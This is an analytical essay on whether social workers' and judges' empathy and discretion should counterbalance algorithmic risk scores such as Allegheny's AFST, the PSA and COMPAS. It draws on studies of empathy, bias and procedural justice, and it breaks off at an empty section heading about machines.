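# Human empathy and discretion as a counterweight to algorithmic risk scores in social care and criminal justice

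## The risk scores and the argument for human judgment

A risk score is a number or category, computed from recorded data, that estimates how likely a particular person is to experience or cause a specified outcome. Child-protection agencies use these scores when deciding which reports of abuse to investigate. Courts use them when deciding whether to release defendants and how to sentence them, and prisons and probation services use them when setting levels of supervision. An official usually makes the final decision. Many of the people who design, buy and study these tools want to keep it that way, partly because the tools can err. They also think a social worker or judge brings something to a case that no score contains, and that strict rules on how to use a score would stifle it.

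The counterweight argument is that human skills should inform a decision alongside the risk score, and that agencies should not tightly prescribe how officials use the tool. Empathy and discretion are quite different, though the argument's defenders tend to mention them together. Empathy is understanding or sharing another person's feelings, while discretion is the authority to choose among permitted decisions by one's own judgment. An official can have either without the other, as when a judge with wide discretion feels nothing for the defendant.

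### From old records to a number

Developers begin with old cases whose endings they know. They pick an outcome that the files record, such as a child's removal from home or a defendant's missed court date, and look for earlier facts that went along with it. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which a Pennsylvania county uses for reports of child abuse and neglect, is a well-documented example. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the first version used logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability:

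p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a recorded fact about a child or family, and each b is a weight. The developers choose the weights that make the probabilities best fit what happened in the old cases. The second version uses LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks the weights and drops predictors that add little.

Agencies then convert the result to a short scale and often set a cut-off above which some response becomes the default. They cannot set the cut-off from data alone, because a lower one catches more of the children who will come to harm but also sends investigators to more families who would have been fine. Allegheny chose its first cut-off to try to capture as many as possible of the children at heightened risk of death or near-death from abuse.

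Researchers usually use the "area under the curve", or AUC, to measure how well a score sorts people. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The AFST's first version reached 0.70 and its second 0.76, so the second still ranks about one pair in four wrongly. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), a check on a pretrial tool in Multnomah County, Oregon, reports that most criminal justice tools fall between 0.60 and 0.70. It also stresses that the tool it studied gives the track record of people who looked similar on a handful of factors, not an actual probability for a single person.

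### Three tools and their readers

Allegheny County began using the AFST in August 2016. When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener enters the details and generates the score, which draws on more than 100 facts about each child on the report. Version 2 uses child welfare, jail, juvenile probation and birth records, among others. Every child gets a number from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest. The screener makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides whether to open an investigation.

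In Version 2, if the highest score is above 17 and any child on the report is under 16, the default is to investigate. If the highest score is below 11 and all the children are at least 12, the default is not to investigate. When neither default applies, staff decide as they see fit. The supervisor may override either default but must document the reasons for dropping a high-risk report. Under Version 1, supervisors referred only 61 percent of "mandatory" reports for investigation. As of 2019, neither investigators nor courts could see the score, though the county was considering a wider use. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a web page still online in October 2026, describes the tool as in current use and says that it should "support, not replace, professional judgment".

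Judges use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when deciding what to do with a defendant before trial. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, built it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 American jurisdictions. *About the Public Safety Assessment*, published by APPR, the organisation that helps courts use the tool, lists the three outcomes the PSA predicts: failing to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent crime. The PSA uses nine factors covering age, criminal history, the current charge and past court attendance. The scoring is public and simple enough to do by hand.

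Suppose a 21-year-old defendant has a pending charge, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date from last year. The failure-to-appear scale adds one point for the pending charge, one for the conviction and two for the missed date. The total of four puts the defendant in group 4 of 6. The new-arrest scale adds two points for being under 23, three for the pending charge, one for the conviction and one for the missed date. The total of seven puts the defendant in group 5 of 6. In Multnomah County, Lovins and Magnuson found that about 35 percent of people in group 4 for failure to appear missed court and received a warrant, compared with 14.5 percent in group 1.

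The PSA makes no recommendations, so each jurisdiction draws up a matrix that pairs those groups with conditions of release. In Multnomah, the conditions range from no monitoring to weekly phone calls with a possible monthly visit. Judges there use the groups to decide how closely to monitor people they have agreed to release on conditions, not to decide whether to jail someone. Judges also typically have information that the nine factors omit, such as the strength of the evidence and the defendant's family ties, work, housing and mental health.

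The PSA is widely used. According to APPR, Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports that 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts use it.

COMPAS, the most controversial of the three, is a commercial product made by Northpointe. It draws on a defendant's criminal file and an interview, and the company keeps its weighting of the answers secret. It scores general, violent and pretrial risk, and also assesses "needs" that staff might address when planning supervision. Bruce Murphy of *Urban Milwaukee*, quoting ProPublica, reports that Wisconsin's corrections department launched it statewide in 2012 and used it at each step from sentencing to parole. The department attached the assessment to the confidential report that a judge reads before sentencing, and prison and parole staff later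 used it to decide how to manage the same person.

Wisconsin's highest court ruled in 2016 that a judge may weigh a COMPAS report so long as it is not the sole factor, and should explain that it is one of many factors, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016). These accounts describe practice a decade ago and do not show how much Wisconsin's judges rely on COMPAS in 2026.

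Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, reports that Michigan planned to start testing a new system on December 1, 2026 that reclassifies prisoners using continuously updated data. The classification affects how freely prisoners move and which activities they can join. Officials expect predictions of violence to become about 30 percent more accurate, but they did not explain in the state's announcement how they calculated that figure.

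### What the numbers leave out

Defenders of human judgment usually start with facts that are never entered in a database. In a survey, half of Allegheny's call screeners said they were confident that the AFST could assess risk. Those who doubted it pointed to individual circumstances and expected improvement, such as when a family was already getting help that worked. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman and three colleagues (2026) found the same complaint in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers said the scores relied too heavily on history and lacked context.

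Some of these gaps come from design choices that developers can reverse. The AFST's designers at first left out the current allegation because they thought the screener would weigh it separately. Screeners asked for it, and Version 2 includes it. Some tools now also draw on caseworkers' written notes, so they aren't limited to numerical data. The complaint is strongest for information nobody has written down yet, such as a parent's manner on the phone that morning.

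Risk scores are also less reliable for rare events, because a formula needs many examples to learn from. Lovins and Magnuson report, for example, that jurisdictions across the country have found the PSA's violence flag unreliable and prone to overstate a person's risk. Multnomah's courts therefore decided to leave the flag out of the report that judges read. In New Mexico, Severson and colleagues also found the PSA less accurate for violent crime than for missed hearings or new arrests in general. Judges may not predict violence any better, because they too have seen few examples and often never learn what became of the people they jailed.

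The records can also be biased. Allegheny left race out of the AFST because including it did not improve accuracy, but the county acknowledges that other predictors, such as criminal history, correlate with race and may carry institutional bias into the score. Up to the end of 2017, 47 percent of Black children scored in the high range of 15 to 20, compared with 39 percent of white children. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) made the best-known charge of this kind, reporting that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, which Northpointe disputed.

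Gaps in the data also cause harm, and sometimes they make it impossible to check for bias. Severson and colleagues started with 53,268 potential cases but had to cut them to 10,872 because jail records in most districts were too poor. Race was missing for nearly two thirds of the sample, so they could not say whether the PSA worked equally well for different racial groups.

The outcome a risk score predicts is nearly always a proxy for what the agency cares about. The county says on its web page that the AFST estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". According to the more exact 2019 document, Version 2 predicts whether a court will place the child outside the home within two years. A child can suffer harm without being removed, and a court can remove a child who would have been safe. The county argues that the outcome is reasonably independent of the agency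 that uses the score, because a judge decides on placement and every party has a lawyer. It also compared scores with hospital records. The rate of hospital visits for self-inflicted injury or suicide was 0.65 percent among children scoring 20 and 0.03 percent among those scoring 1. This is good evidence that placement risk and harm are associated, though not that they are the same.

Courts face the same difficulty because the PSA predicts arrests, which depend on where the police are as well as on who commits crimes. Even a missed hearing can mislead. PBS Wisconsin followed a defendant whom a Dane County court commissioner released in 2018 on the PSA's recommendation, in what the commissioner called a "close call". The man missed his sentencing on the morning of October 5 but turned up the same day, having mistaken the time. Someone in the courtroom can distinguish that mistake from flight,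 but the distinction is lost when the record contains only "failed to appear".

### Snow's version of the argument

The makers and buyers of these tools mostly agree that a person should stay in charge. *COMPAS*, a set of training slides from the Wisconsin Department of Corrections, lists "replacement for professional discretion" among the things that the tool is not. Severson and colleagues advise New Mexico to combine the PSA with judicial discretion and the facts of each case. Such statements support human judgment but give little detail about what it contributes.

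Thea Snow, a researcher on government innovation, wrote *Decision-making in the Age of the Algorithm* (2019) for the British innovation foundation Nesta. The guide explains how public agencies can introduce predictive tools to frontline staff. Snow recommends that staff combine a tool's output with their own judgment when making decisions, which she calls "artificing". She says people must check the tools because they handle rare events poorly and often learn from incomplete or biased data. She also gives a reason for human judgment that would hold even if engineers fixed these problems: "A machine can never know how it feels to be another person." She argues that people's empathy, insight and knowledge of practice should continue to inform decisions.

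Later, the guide recommends that agencies allow staff some flexibility in how they use a tool, because an overly prescriptive approach would probably undermine their ability to express the "humanness" that is supposed to balance it. By "prescriptive", Snow means rules that fix how, and how far, an official must follow a tool. *From satisficing to artificing* (Snow, 2021), an article in *Data & Policy*, repeats the point almost word for word, but names intuition as well as empathy as a uniquely human skill. Snow cites a 2008 work by Eileen Munro, a leading British scholar of child protection, for the idea that professional judgment keeps such skills in use. Munro does not endorse intuition uncritically, though, and Snow cites the same work on confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to miss the rest.

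The 2019 guide gives two further reasons for flexibility. One is that staff dislike tools that take away their discretion, so they tend not to use them. The other is that a tool deserves more trust in common cases than in unusual ones, and a fixed rule cannot easily allow for the difference. Both reasons support discretion whether or not empathy has any value in these decisions.

Snow places artificing between two failures that psychologists had already named, automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is following a tool's output when other evidence should have changed the decision, either by acting on bad advice or by failing to act because the tool gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is ignoring or distrusting a tool, often after seeing it make a mistake. Both matter most for street-level bureaucrats, political scientists' term for public employees who deal directly with citizens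 and decide their cases, such as social workers and police officers. Most of the 13 children's services practitioners Snow interviewed combined the tool with their own judgment in some way.

### Satisficing, expertise and bias

The word "artificing" plays on "satisficing", a term from the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Simon argued that administrators cannot examine every option and consequence. They go through the facts they can get in the time they have, then use intuition to reach a decision that is good enough, though perhaps not the best. The social workers Snow describes in an earlier Nesta post, *Human vs Machine*, work this way. They take calls about children's welfare in London and must get through 10 to 15 cases a day. A tool can take in far more of the file than they can. But if they combine its output with their own judgment,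 the decision still involves some intuition, and its quality depends on how good that intuition is.

Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust expert judgment. The naturalistic decision-making school grew out of studies of chess masters and fire commanders, who often make good decisions without comparing alternatives. Its members attribute this skill to patterns learned over a career. The heuristics and biases school began with Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky and focuses on the systematic errors that mental shortcuts produce. Naturalistic researchers tend to distrust algorithms, while those in the heuristics and biases school would replace informal judgment with them wherever possible.

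In 2009 Kahneman wrote a paper with Gary Klein, a leader of the first school, and the two found that they disagreed less than they had expected. Both accepted that bias and expert intuition exist. They concluded that intuition can be trusted when the environment is regular enough to predict and people have had a proper chance to learn its regularities, and that feeling confident is not a reliable guide to whether an intuition is right.

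That conclusion is a problem for the argument that human judgment can act as a counterweight to risk scores, at least in child protection. A fire commander soon finds out whether a floor held, but Snow concedes in her 2019 guide that feedback on frontline decisions has traditionally been irregular and of low quality, which makes expertise hard to acquire. She suggests that the tools might help, since they record what happened in every case.

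Two of Snow's invented examples in the earlier post involve a social worker called Molly who overrides a risk tool. In the first, she takes a call about a girl who has missed a week of school. The tool rates the girl low risk, but her mother sounds wildly erratic on the phone. Molly has spoken to thousands of parents in 20 years, recognises what may be acute psychosis, and escalates the case. In the second, a neighbour reports shouting, slammed doors and crying. The tool again gives a low risk rating, and Molly again sends someone to visit, this time because a colleague told her that morning about a child who died after a similar report. Snow calls the first "expert artificing" and the second "biased artificing".

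On paper, both are overrides of a low score. A rule loose enough to permit the first also permits the second, and a supervisor reading the file might struggle to tell them apart. The first example also shows less empathy than one might expect, because Molly's skill there is recognising a pattern, which she could do without sharing the mother's feelings. She may well feel more in the second example.

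### The argument in four premises

Set out in order, the counterweight argument runs like this:

1. Risk scores leave out things that matter to the decision.
2. People can supply those things through empathy and discretion.
3. What people supply makes decisions better.
4. Prescriptive use of a tool suppresses what people supply.

The first three premises support keeping human judgment in the decision, and the fourth supports keeping the rules loose. Someone can accept the first part of this conclusion and reject the second.

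Premise 1 is the easiest to accept, but it does the least to settle the argument. Where a score omits something that staff could record, the simpler remedy may be to change the tool, as Allegheny did with the current allegation. Premise 2 combines empathy, a capacity that might reveal something about a family or a defendant, with discretion, which only permits officials to act on whatever they have in mind, including prejudice.

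Premise 3 therefore holds only if the good that people add outweighs the error they add, which a list of the tool's faults cannot show. Premise 4 depends on how strict the rules are. Requiring a written reason for an override is much less strict than banning overrides, and might discourage Molly from reacting to the morning's story while leaving her free to use her expertise. Allegheny has tried something close to this, and reported in 2019 that its defaults had brought staff only slightly closer to the score, so if the rules suppressed any good judgment, they did not suppress much.

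"Better" in premise 3 can mean at least three things. A decision may be more accurate, more often identifying the children who will come to harm or the defendants who will miss court. It may be more just, treating people as they deserve and like cases alike. Or it may be better for the person concerned, who gets a hearing, an explanation or useful help. Snow writes of "better decision-making" without choosing among these meanings, and they can conflict. The PSA adds two points to the new-arrest score of anyone under 23. That may well improve the prediction, but many people think youth makes an offender less blameworthy, and a judge who discounts those points could make the decision less accurate and more just. A call screener who listens patiently to a frightened mother may send the same investigator she would have sent without listening. Her patience would not have made the decision more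 accurate, but the mother might still say it mattered a good deal.

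## What empathy contributes and where it misleads

The patient call screener shows the mother empathy, but it is unclear how that empathy affects the decision. Some defenders of human judgment think it helps a great deal. Kerr (2023) argues in *In defence of human intelligence (and fallibility) in social work* that empathy is key to how social workers respond to messy lives, and that the fallibility behind their mistakes also makes empathy possible. The claim is hard to test as it stands, because people use "empathy" for several different capacities, and one that helps with one part of a decision may harm another part.

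### Three kinds of empathy and three jobs

Perspective-taking is working out what another person thinks, feels and wants. Shared feeling is having some of the same emotion, as when a social worker leaves a house feeling some of the parent's dread. Concern is caring how the other person fares. The psychologist Daniel Batson defines it as "other-oriented emotion felt for someone in need" in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), and counts sympathy, compassion and tenderness as examples.

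A person can have one of these without the others. A con artist reads his victims well and does not care what happens to them. A nurse can be deeply concerned for a screaming toddler without feeling any of the child's terror, and probably does the job better as a result. Researchers who study social workers often measure only the outward signs of empathy. In *What does empathy sound like in social work communication?*, Lynch, Newlands and Forrester scored recorded visits by how far the worker tried to understand the parent's point of view and feelings. They could judge only the worker's words, so a worker who felt nothing could still have scored well.

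Empathy might help an official find facts, weigh them, or treat the person with respect whatever the outcome. A hypothetical visit shows how these three uses differ.

A neighbour reports that four-year-old Ben was alone in a flat at night. The risk score is high, and a social worker visits his mother, Leanne. If the worker asks only whether Leanne left him alone, she will say yes, for two hours. If the worker asks what the evenings have been like lately, and waits, Leanne may explain that her own mother used to mind Ben during her night shifts, that her mother died in March, and that she has been drinking since. Some of this helps Leanne's case and some damages it, but none of it was in the file. Finding these facts mostly takes perspective-taking, because the worker has to sense what Leanne is afraid to say.

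The worker must then choose between offering childcare and help with the drinking, and asking a court to remove Ben. The worker cannot judge how bad each option would be from the facts alone. If removed, Ben would be safe at night, but he would lose his mother, at least for a while, just after losing his grandmother. A worker who cannot imagine what the separation, or another night alone in the flat, would be like for him will weigh the two badly.

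If the worker decides to remove Ben, she can tell Leanne in person, explain why, listen to her objections and give her time to pack Ben's blanket. Ben still leaves, but the worker has treated Leanne as somebody whose loss matters.

### Whether parents say more to a worker who listens

Donald Forrester, a British social work researcher, and his colleagues have produced much of the evidence on fact-finding. For *Communication skills in child protection* (2007), Forrester, Kershaw and colleagues taped 24 interviews between social workers and an actor playing a parent, using two scenarios that differed in seriousness. They rated the workers' skills and how much the "parent" resisted and disclosed. Of the skills they rated, empathy had the strongest effect on the actor's responses, and empathic workers met less resistance and were told more. The researchers found no link between empathy and failing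 to raise concerns.

The study was small, and the actor had no child to lose. A real parent may reasonably fear that whatever she says will end up in a court report, and may be most careful with the worker who seems easiest to talk to. Whittaker (2024), who used recordings of real conversations, noted that nobody had yet studied how a worker's skill affects clients' responses in child and family social work. Social Care Wales is more confident in its official guidance, *Communicating with families in difficult situations*, where it tells practitioners that more empathic and less confrontational communication can make families more open and cooperative, citing two papers by Forrester's group.

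Social workers do not show much empathy on these visits. Forrester, McCambridge and colleagues (2008), in *How do Child and Family Social Workers Talk to Parents*, found a great deal of confrontation and very little listening in the responses they collected. Lynch, Newlands and Forrester then studied 110 recorded visits by 73 workers in an English child-protection service and found an average empathy score of 1.97 out of 5. Workers scored 1 or 2 in 87 recordings, and 4 or 5 in only five.

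The transcripts show what the low scorers missed. In one 17-minute home visit about a mother's drinking, the worker asked 29 closed questions and one open question, and got mostly one-word answers. In another conversation about alcohol, a mother mentioned that she was grieving for her own mother, and the worker moved on to her first experience of drinking. A third mother said that a man "completely controls me" and that it was making her nervous, and the worker replied that the information had been passed to a domestic abuse worker. A worker could easily have missed Leanne's explanation in the same way. The counterweight argument relies on people supplying something that a score lacks, and in most of these visits the workers had the capacity to do so but did not use it.

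Training might be the remedy. In *A randomized controlled trial of training in Motivational Interviewing for child protection*, Forrester, Westlake and colleagues tested this in a London local authority. They randomly assigned social workers to receive training straight away or after the study. Motivational interviewing is a counselling method in which the worker listens closely and draws out the client's own reasons for change. The training consisted of four days of workshops, eight weekly coaching sessions and then monthly meetings. The researchers also randomly assigned 67 families to trained workers and 98 to untrained ones.

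Empathy improved more than any other skill, and the trained workers were no less clear about their concerns. But overall skill in the method rose only from 2.49 to 2.91 out of 5, and the families did not seem to notice. Parents with trained workers rated their working relationship with the social worker about the same as other parents did, both shortly after the recorded visit and 20 weeks later. The two groups of parents also made identical progress towards their own goals. Forrester and colleagues suggest that the gain in skill was too small to matter, and that many families had minor problems and saw little of their worker. They did not measure how much parents disclosed, so the trial does not show whether the trained workers learned more.

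*What is the relationship between worker skills and outcomes for families* (Forrester, Westlake and colleagues, 2019) analysed workers' skills in the same project, whether or not they had received the training. It covered 127 families and combined empathy with two similar skills under the name "relationship building". Parents whose workers did this well were more engaged, but across the whole sample relationship building had no significant association with any other outcome. "Good authority", which meant being purposeful, clear about concerns and focused on the child, was more closely associated with improvements in family life. Workers skilled in one tended to be skilled in the other, so nobody has to choose between them. The study is correlational, and its outcomes came largely from parents' own reports, with no direct measure of how the children fared.

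The evidence review *Child and family social worker knowledge and skills* found only two studies that tried to quantify the effect of social workers' skills on families, both Forrester's. People probably tell more to someone who listens, but no one has shown that an empathic visit leads to a more accurate decision. None of these studies compared what a worker learned with what a risk score had already taken into account.

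### Knowing what a decision will cost

Weighing is a separate task because a risk score, even a perfect one, covers only part of a decision. Let p be the chance that Ben comes to serious harm if he stays, H how bad that harm would be, and R how bad removal would be for him and Leanne. If removal would prevent the harm, and nothing else matters, the worker should seek it when

p × H > R, or equivalently p > R / H.

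The score is at best an estimate of p. Someone has to supply H and R, which greatly affect the decision. If the worker thinks the harm would be four times as bad as removal, she should act whenever the risk is above 25 percent. If she then realises that removal would hurt Ben twice as much as she had assumed, the threshold rises to 50 percent. At a risk of 40 percent, she would switch from acting to not acting without disputing the score.

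In *Safford Unified School District v. Redding* (2009), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether school officials acted lawfully when they made a 13-year-old girl expose herself in a search for painkillers. The answer depended partly on how intrusive the search was. At the hearing, one justice compared it to changing for gym. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then the only woman on the court, later said of her colleagues that they had never been a 13-year-old girl. The court ruled eight to one that the search was unconstitutional. A judge who could not see the search from the girl's side would have misjudged how intrusive it was, though reaching the court's result did not require sharing her distress.

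This is a good argument that weighing harms requires perspective-taking, but it is less clear that the caseworker must do it. An agency weighs the same harms when it chooses a cut-off, and it could first listen to parents and to adults who grew up in care. The caseworker would then need her own empathy only where a family's situation is unusual, as Ben's is because of his grandmother's death. Testing whether empathic officials weigh harms better would also be hard, because case files don't show how much a separation ought to have counted.

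### Respect and its effects

Forrester and colleagues write that anyone involved with children's services would have a right to a respectful, clear and purposeful social worker even if this made no difference to outcomes. Researchers have still looked for practical benefits, and the most striking result comes from probation and parole.

*A scalable empathic supervision intervention to mitigate recidivism from probation and parole* (Okonofua, Saadatian and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that randomly assigned 216 officers in a large American city, who supervised about 20,478 people, to one of two 30-minute online exercises. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates programmes, officers in the empathy group wrote about why they had taken the job and read an article on mutually respectful relationships. They also read about an officer who had abused his power,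 and rated how responsible all officers were for it. Then they rated how responsible all people on probation were for a crime committed by one of them. The aim was to undermine "collective blame", the habit of holding a whole group responsible for what one member did. Finally, they wrote a letter of advice to a new colleague. The control group did a similar exercise about using technology to be better organised.

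Over the next ten months, recidivism was 13 percent lower among people whose officers had done the empathy exercise. That is a large effect for a half-hour exercise, but officers have some influence over the measure. The researchers defined recidivism as the share of an officer's caseload in custody each month. An officer who learns of a missed appointment can report it or give a warning, so more forgiving officers could lower the figure without anybody behaving better. The researchers could not follow individuals to check whether this happened, because the department's records gave only totals for each officer.

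The paper's abstract reports a fall in both violations and recidivism, but CrimeSolutions found no statistically significant difference in violations. Anwar (2021), in *When parole, probation officers choose empathy, returns to jail decline*, an article from the researchers' own university, suggests that better relationships played a key role but acknowledges that the study did not identify specifically what kept people from reoffending. If the cause was leniency, the trial is evidence about discretion at least as much as about empathy.

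Stevenson (2023) argues in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* that most criminal justice reforms show little lasting effect when researchers evaluate them with the strongest methods. A short online exercise that still had an effect ten months later would be a remarkable exception, and a single trial in one city is not enough to establish that it did.

Other studies of supervision have had mixed results. Taxman (2015) reports a trial at six sites in which 253 parolees joined a scheme that brought them together with their parole officer and a therapist, while 227 had ordinary supervision. Those in the scheme rated their relationship with their officer more highly and had fewer violations, though the therapist may have contributed as much as the officer's manner. In a small Dutch study, *Managing Risk or Supporting Desistance?*, whether men on parole experienced their supervision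 as supportive or as surveillance did not seem to affect whether they gave up crime.

Research on procedural justice offers firmer evidence for a more modest benefit. This field studies how people judge the way an authority treated them, apart from what it decided. The psychologist Tom Tyler has found in surveys that people regard an authority as more legitimate when it lets them speak, treats them politely and seems to care about their situation, even if it decides against them.

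In a 1990 experiment by E. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students did a task for which the experimenter set a target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set it, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and some not at all. The students who spoke too late still thought the procedure fairer than those who never spoke did, and those who spoke in time thought it fairer still. People apparently value being heard for its own sake as well as for the chance to make a difference.

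A kind manner can make a bad decision seem fair and lead people to accept it, and an agency trying to limit complaints has a motive to use kindness this way. Leanne might thank the social worker and never learn that she had grounds to appeal.

### A right to empathy in place of a right to a human decision

Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of administrative law, has made a legal proposal based on the value of respectful treatment. He expects agencies to automate many decisions that officials now make, and he thinks well-tested systems could be more accurate and consistent than the officials. As evidence of officials' inconsistency, he cites a 2011 study of the 15 most active judges in one office that hears claims for disability benefits. One judge granted fewer than 10 percent of claims and another more than 90 percent.

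Coglianese worries that a government could become more accurate and fairer while losing its capacity to care, and that American law would allow it. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to decide what procedure a person is due by balancing three things: the private interest at stake, how far a further safeguard would reduce errors, and the cost to the government. A cheap and accurate automated system does well on that test, under which listening to people matters only if it prevents mistakes.

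Some lawyers would respond with a right to a human decision. Coglianese thinks this is a poor way to protect empathy, since many human decisions are not empathic and people would have to accept all the flaws of human decision-making. He suggests that courts instead define a right to human empathy, asking whether a person's interest is important enough that the agency must offer human contact and help alongside the automated process. His model is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials could cut off someone's welfare payments. He also hopes that automation will free staff for this work, and cites a study which found that federal employees spend about 2 percent of their time communicating with people outside their agencies.

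The proposal separates empathy from the decision. Somebody would sit with Leanne, explain what was happening and help her respond, while a formula, or an official bound by one, decided whether to seek Ben's removal. An agency could prescribe exactly how its risk score is used and still respect her right. Valuing empathy because people deserve a hearing is therefore a reason to support listening, but not by itself a reason to support overrides. Snow moves directly from empathy to flexible rules, and Coglianese's proposal shows that this step needs a separate argument.

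The separation cannot be complete, though. If Leanne tells the listener that the neighbour has a grudge and has made false reports before, someone has to be able to act on it. Otherwise the conversation is only for show, and the 1990 experiment with students suggests that people notice when they are heard too late to affect the decision. But the listener does not need full discretion. She could enter the new fact in the record and require a supervisor to review the case again. Whether a machine could do the listening is a separate question. Coglianese assumes that people will remain good at this kind of work.

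### The case against empathy

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that empathy, mainly in the sense of sharing another person's feelings, is a bad guide to decisions about other people's welfare. He compares it to a spotlight, which picks out one person and leaves everybody else in the dark. We can feel with only one or two people at a time, and a thousand sufferers do not move us a thousand times as much as one. We also feel more readily with people who are attractive or who resemble us.

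Bloom gives the example of a Massachusetts programme that released prisoners temporarily. In 1987 Willie Horton, a convicted murderer who had absconded while on release, raped a woman and attacked her fiancé. The public was horrified, and the programme became a political disaster. Yet Bloom points out that it may have reduced crime overall, since prisoners who took part were less likely to reoffend. People could empathise with Horton's victims but not with those the programme may have spared from crime, because nobody knew who they were.

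Molly's second override in Snow's example fits this pattern. Her feeling for the dead child in her colleague's story was real, but it was not evidence about the family she was assessing.

Bloom's claim that empathy is innumerate has weaker experimental support than it once seemed to. Psychologists have long reported that people give more to help an identified victim than unidentified ones. Gilad Feldman and his co-authors recount that a well-known 2005 paper found that this effect held only for a single victim and that empathic emotions drove it. Later attempts to replicate the effect have had very mixed results.

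The evidence on partiality is more direct. *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson, 1995) reports two experiments in which people decided how to share out something that affected others' welfare. In one, participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a seriously ill girl on a charity's waiting list. The researchers told some to listen objectively and others to imagine how Sheri felt. All could then move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children with a stronger claim. Those who had imagined her feelings were more likely to do so. In the other experiment, people who favoured someone they felt for agreed that this was less fair and less moral, so empathy did not seem to have changed their idea of fairness.

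A social worker with too few places in a family support programme is in a similar position. She has met Leanne, but not the parents further up the list. However, the participants were not professionals and did not have to justify their decisions to a supervisor. Induced empathy also does not always change behaviour. Lönnqvist and Walkowitz (2019), in *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity*, found that it made people no more generous in a game played for real money. But generous players in such a game give up their own money, whereas moving Sheri up the list made other children wait longer. Officials who move someone up a queue also give up nothing themselves, so Batson's experiment is probably the better guide to what they would do.

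### Empathy for everyone affected

One reply to Bloom is that his criticism doesn't apply to perspective-taking. He largely accepts this, since he regards understanding other people as useful and objects mainly to feeling what they feel. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) view empathy in general more favourably, arguing in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* that reasoning and empathy work together when people help others.

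Batson's experiment makes the reply harder to rely on. The participants who favoured Sheri had been told to imagine how she felt, which is an exercise in perspective-taking. Understanding her led to concern, and that concern led them to favour her. An official who sets out only to understand Leanne may likewise become concerned for her and then partial to her. Part of the problem was also that the participants took up one child's perspective and never heard from the others.

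When Barack Obama said in 2009 that he wanted judges with empathy, critics took him to mean judges who would favour the weak. Two American legal scholars, Susan Bandes and Thomas Colby, replied that empathy means understanding people and does not commit a judge to taking their side. A good judge tries to see the case as each party sees it, the landlord as well as the tenant. Bandes and Colby add that judges cannot avoid empathy by trying to be neutral. A judge who makes no special effort to empathise will still understand some litigants easily, usually those whose lives resemble the judge's own, and will mistake that ease for objectivity.

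The answer works best in a courtroom, where every party has a chance to speak, and less well in Leanne's kitchen. The social worker may spend an hour with Leanne and a few minutes with Ben, who is four and cannot say what another year like this one would do to him. She will never meet the family who would get the support place if Leanne did not. She can try to imagine them all, but even with good intentions she will feel more for the person in the room. The risk score can be a counterweight to empathy here, because it puts Leanne's family on the same scale as families the worker has never seen and is not affected by Leanne's distress.

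For that reason, empathy in an individual case is least reliable for weighing, though nobody can weigh well without some understanding of what removal or prison is like. Weighing is safer with a judge who hears all sides, or with officials who choose a cut-off after listening to many families.

The case for empathy is stronger in fact-finding. Sympathy can make a worker too ready to believe what she hears, but she and a supervisor can both check whether Leanne's mother died in March. The case is strongest for empathy as a way of showing respect, because it does not depend on a disputed effect on reoffending. Explaining a decision properly to Leanne takes nothing from other families except time, though busy staff have little to spare. An agency can ask its workers to listen, write down what they learn and explain what they decide without letting them depart from the score whenever they feel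 they should.

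## Whether empathy and insight are uniquely human

In her guide for Nesta, Snow recommends artificing partly because it "reserves a place for some uniquely human skills". Of the 36 patients and supporters interviewed for *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*, 26 made a similar assumption, that only humans have empathy.

Comparing people with language models is harder than comparing them with risk scores, which nobody claims have empathy. Language models are AI systems that learn to read and write prose from vast amounts of text. If one could supply the empathy and insight that Snow wants from people, an agency could use it alongside the score and would have one fewer reason to let staff depart from both.

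### Feeling, words and observation

The claim that empathy and insight are uniquely human may mean that machines cannot feel with anyone, so no machine could share Leanne's dread of losing Ben. It may also mean that machines cannot produce the understanding and words that come from empathy, such as working out what she is afraid to say and answering in a way that helps. Or it may mean that machines cannot take in what a social worker observes, such as a bare fridge or a frightened child. Machines could feel nothing and still be able to do the other two, just as a chess program can win without wanting to.

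The counterweight argument requires only that the official supply something the score lacks, even if another machine could supply it too. But agencies can change their tools, so whether empathy and insight are uniquely human affects how long the argument will hold.

Each claim also supports a different practice, so it matters which one someone relies on. If Leanne deserves to have somebody care what happens to her, the claim about feeling matters most. If the aim is to get her to talk and to understand her answers, the claim about words and understanding matters more. Overriding a score depends most on the claim about observation, because a worker who departs from the score should be able to point to something about the family that the tool missed.

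### Machines that write compassionate replies

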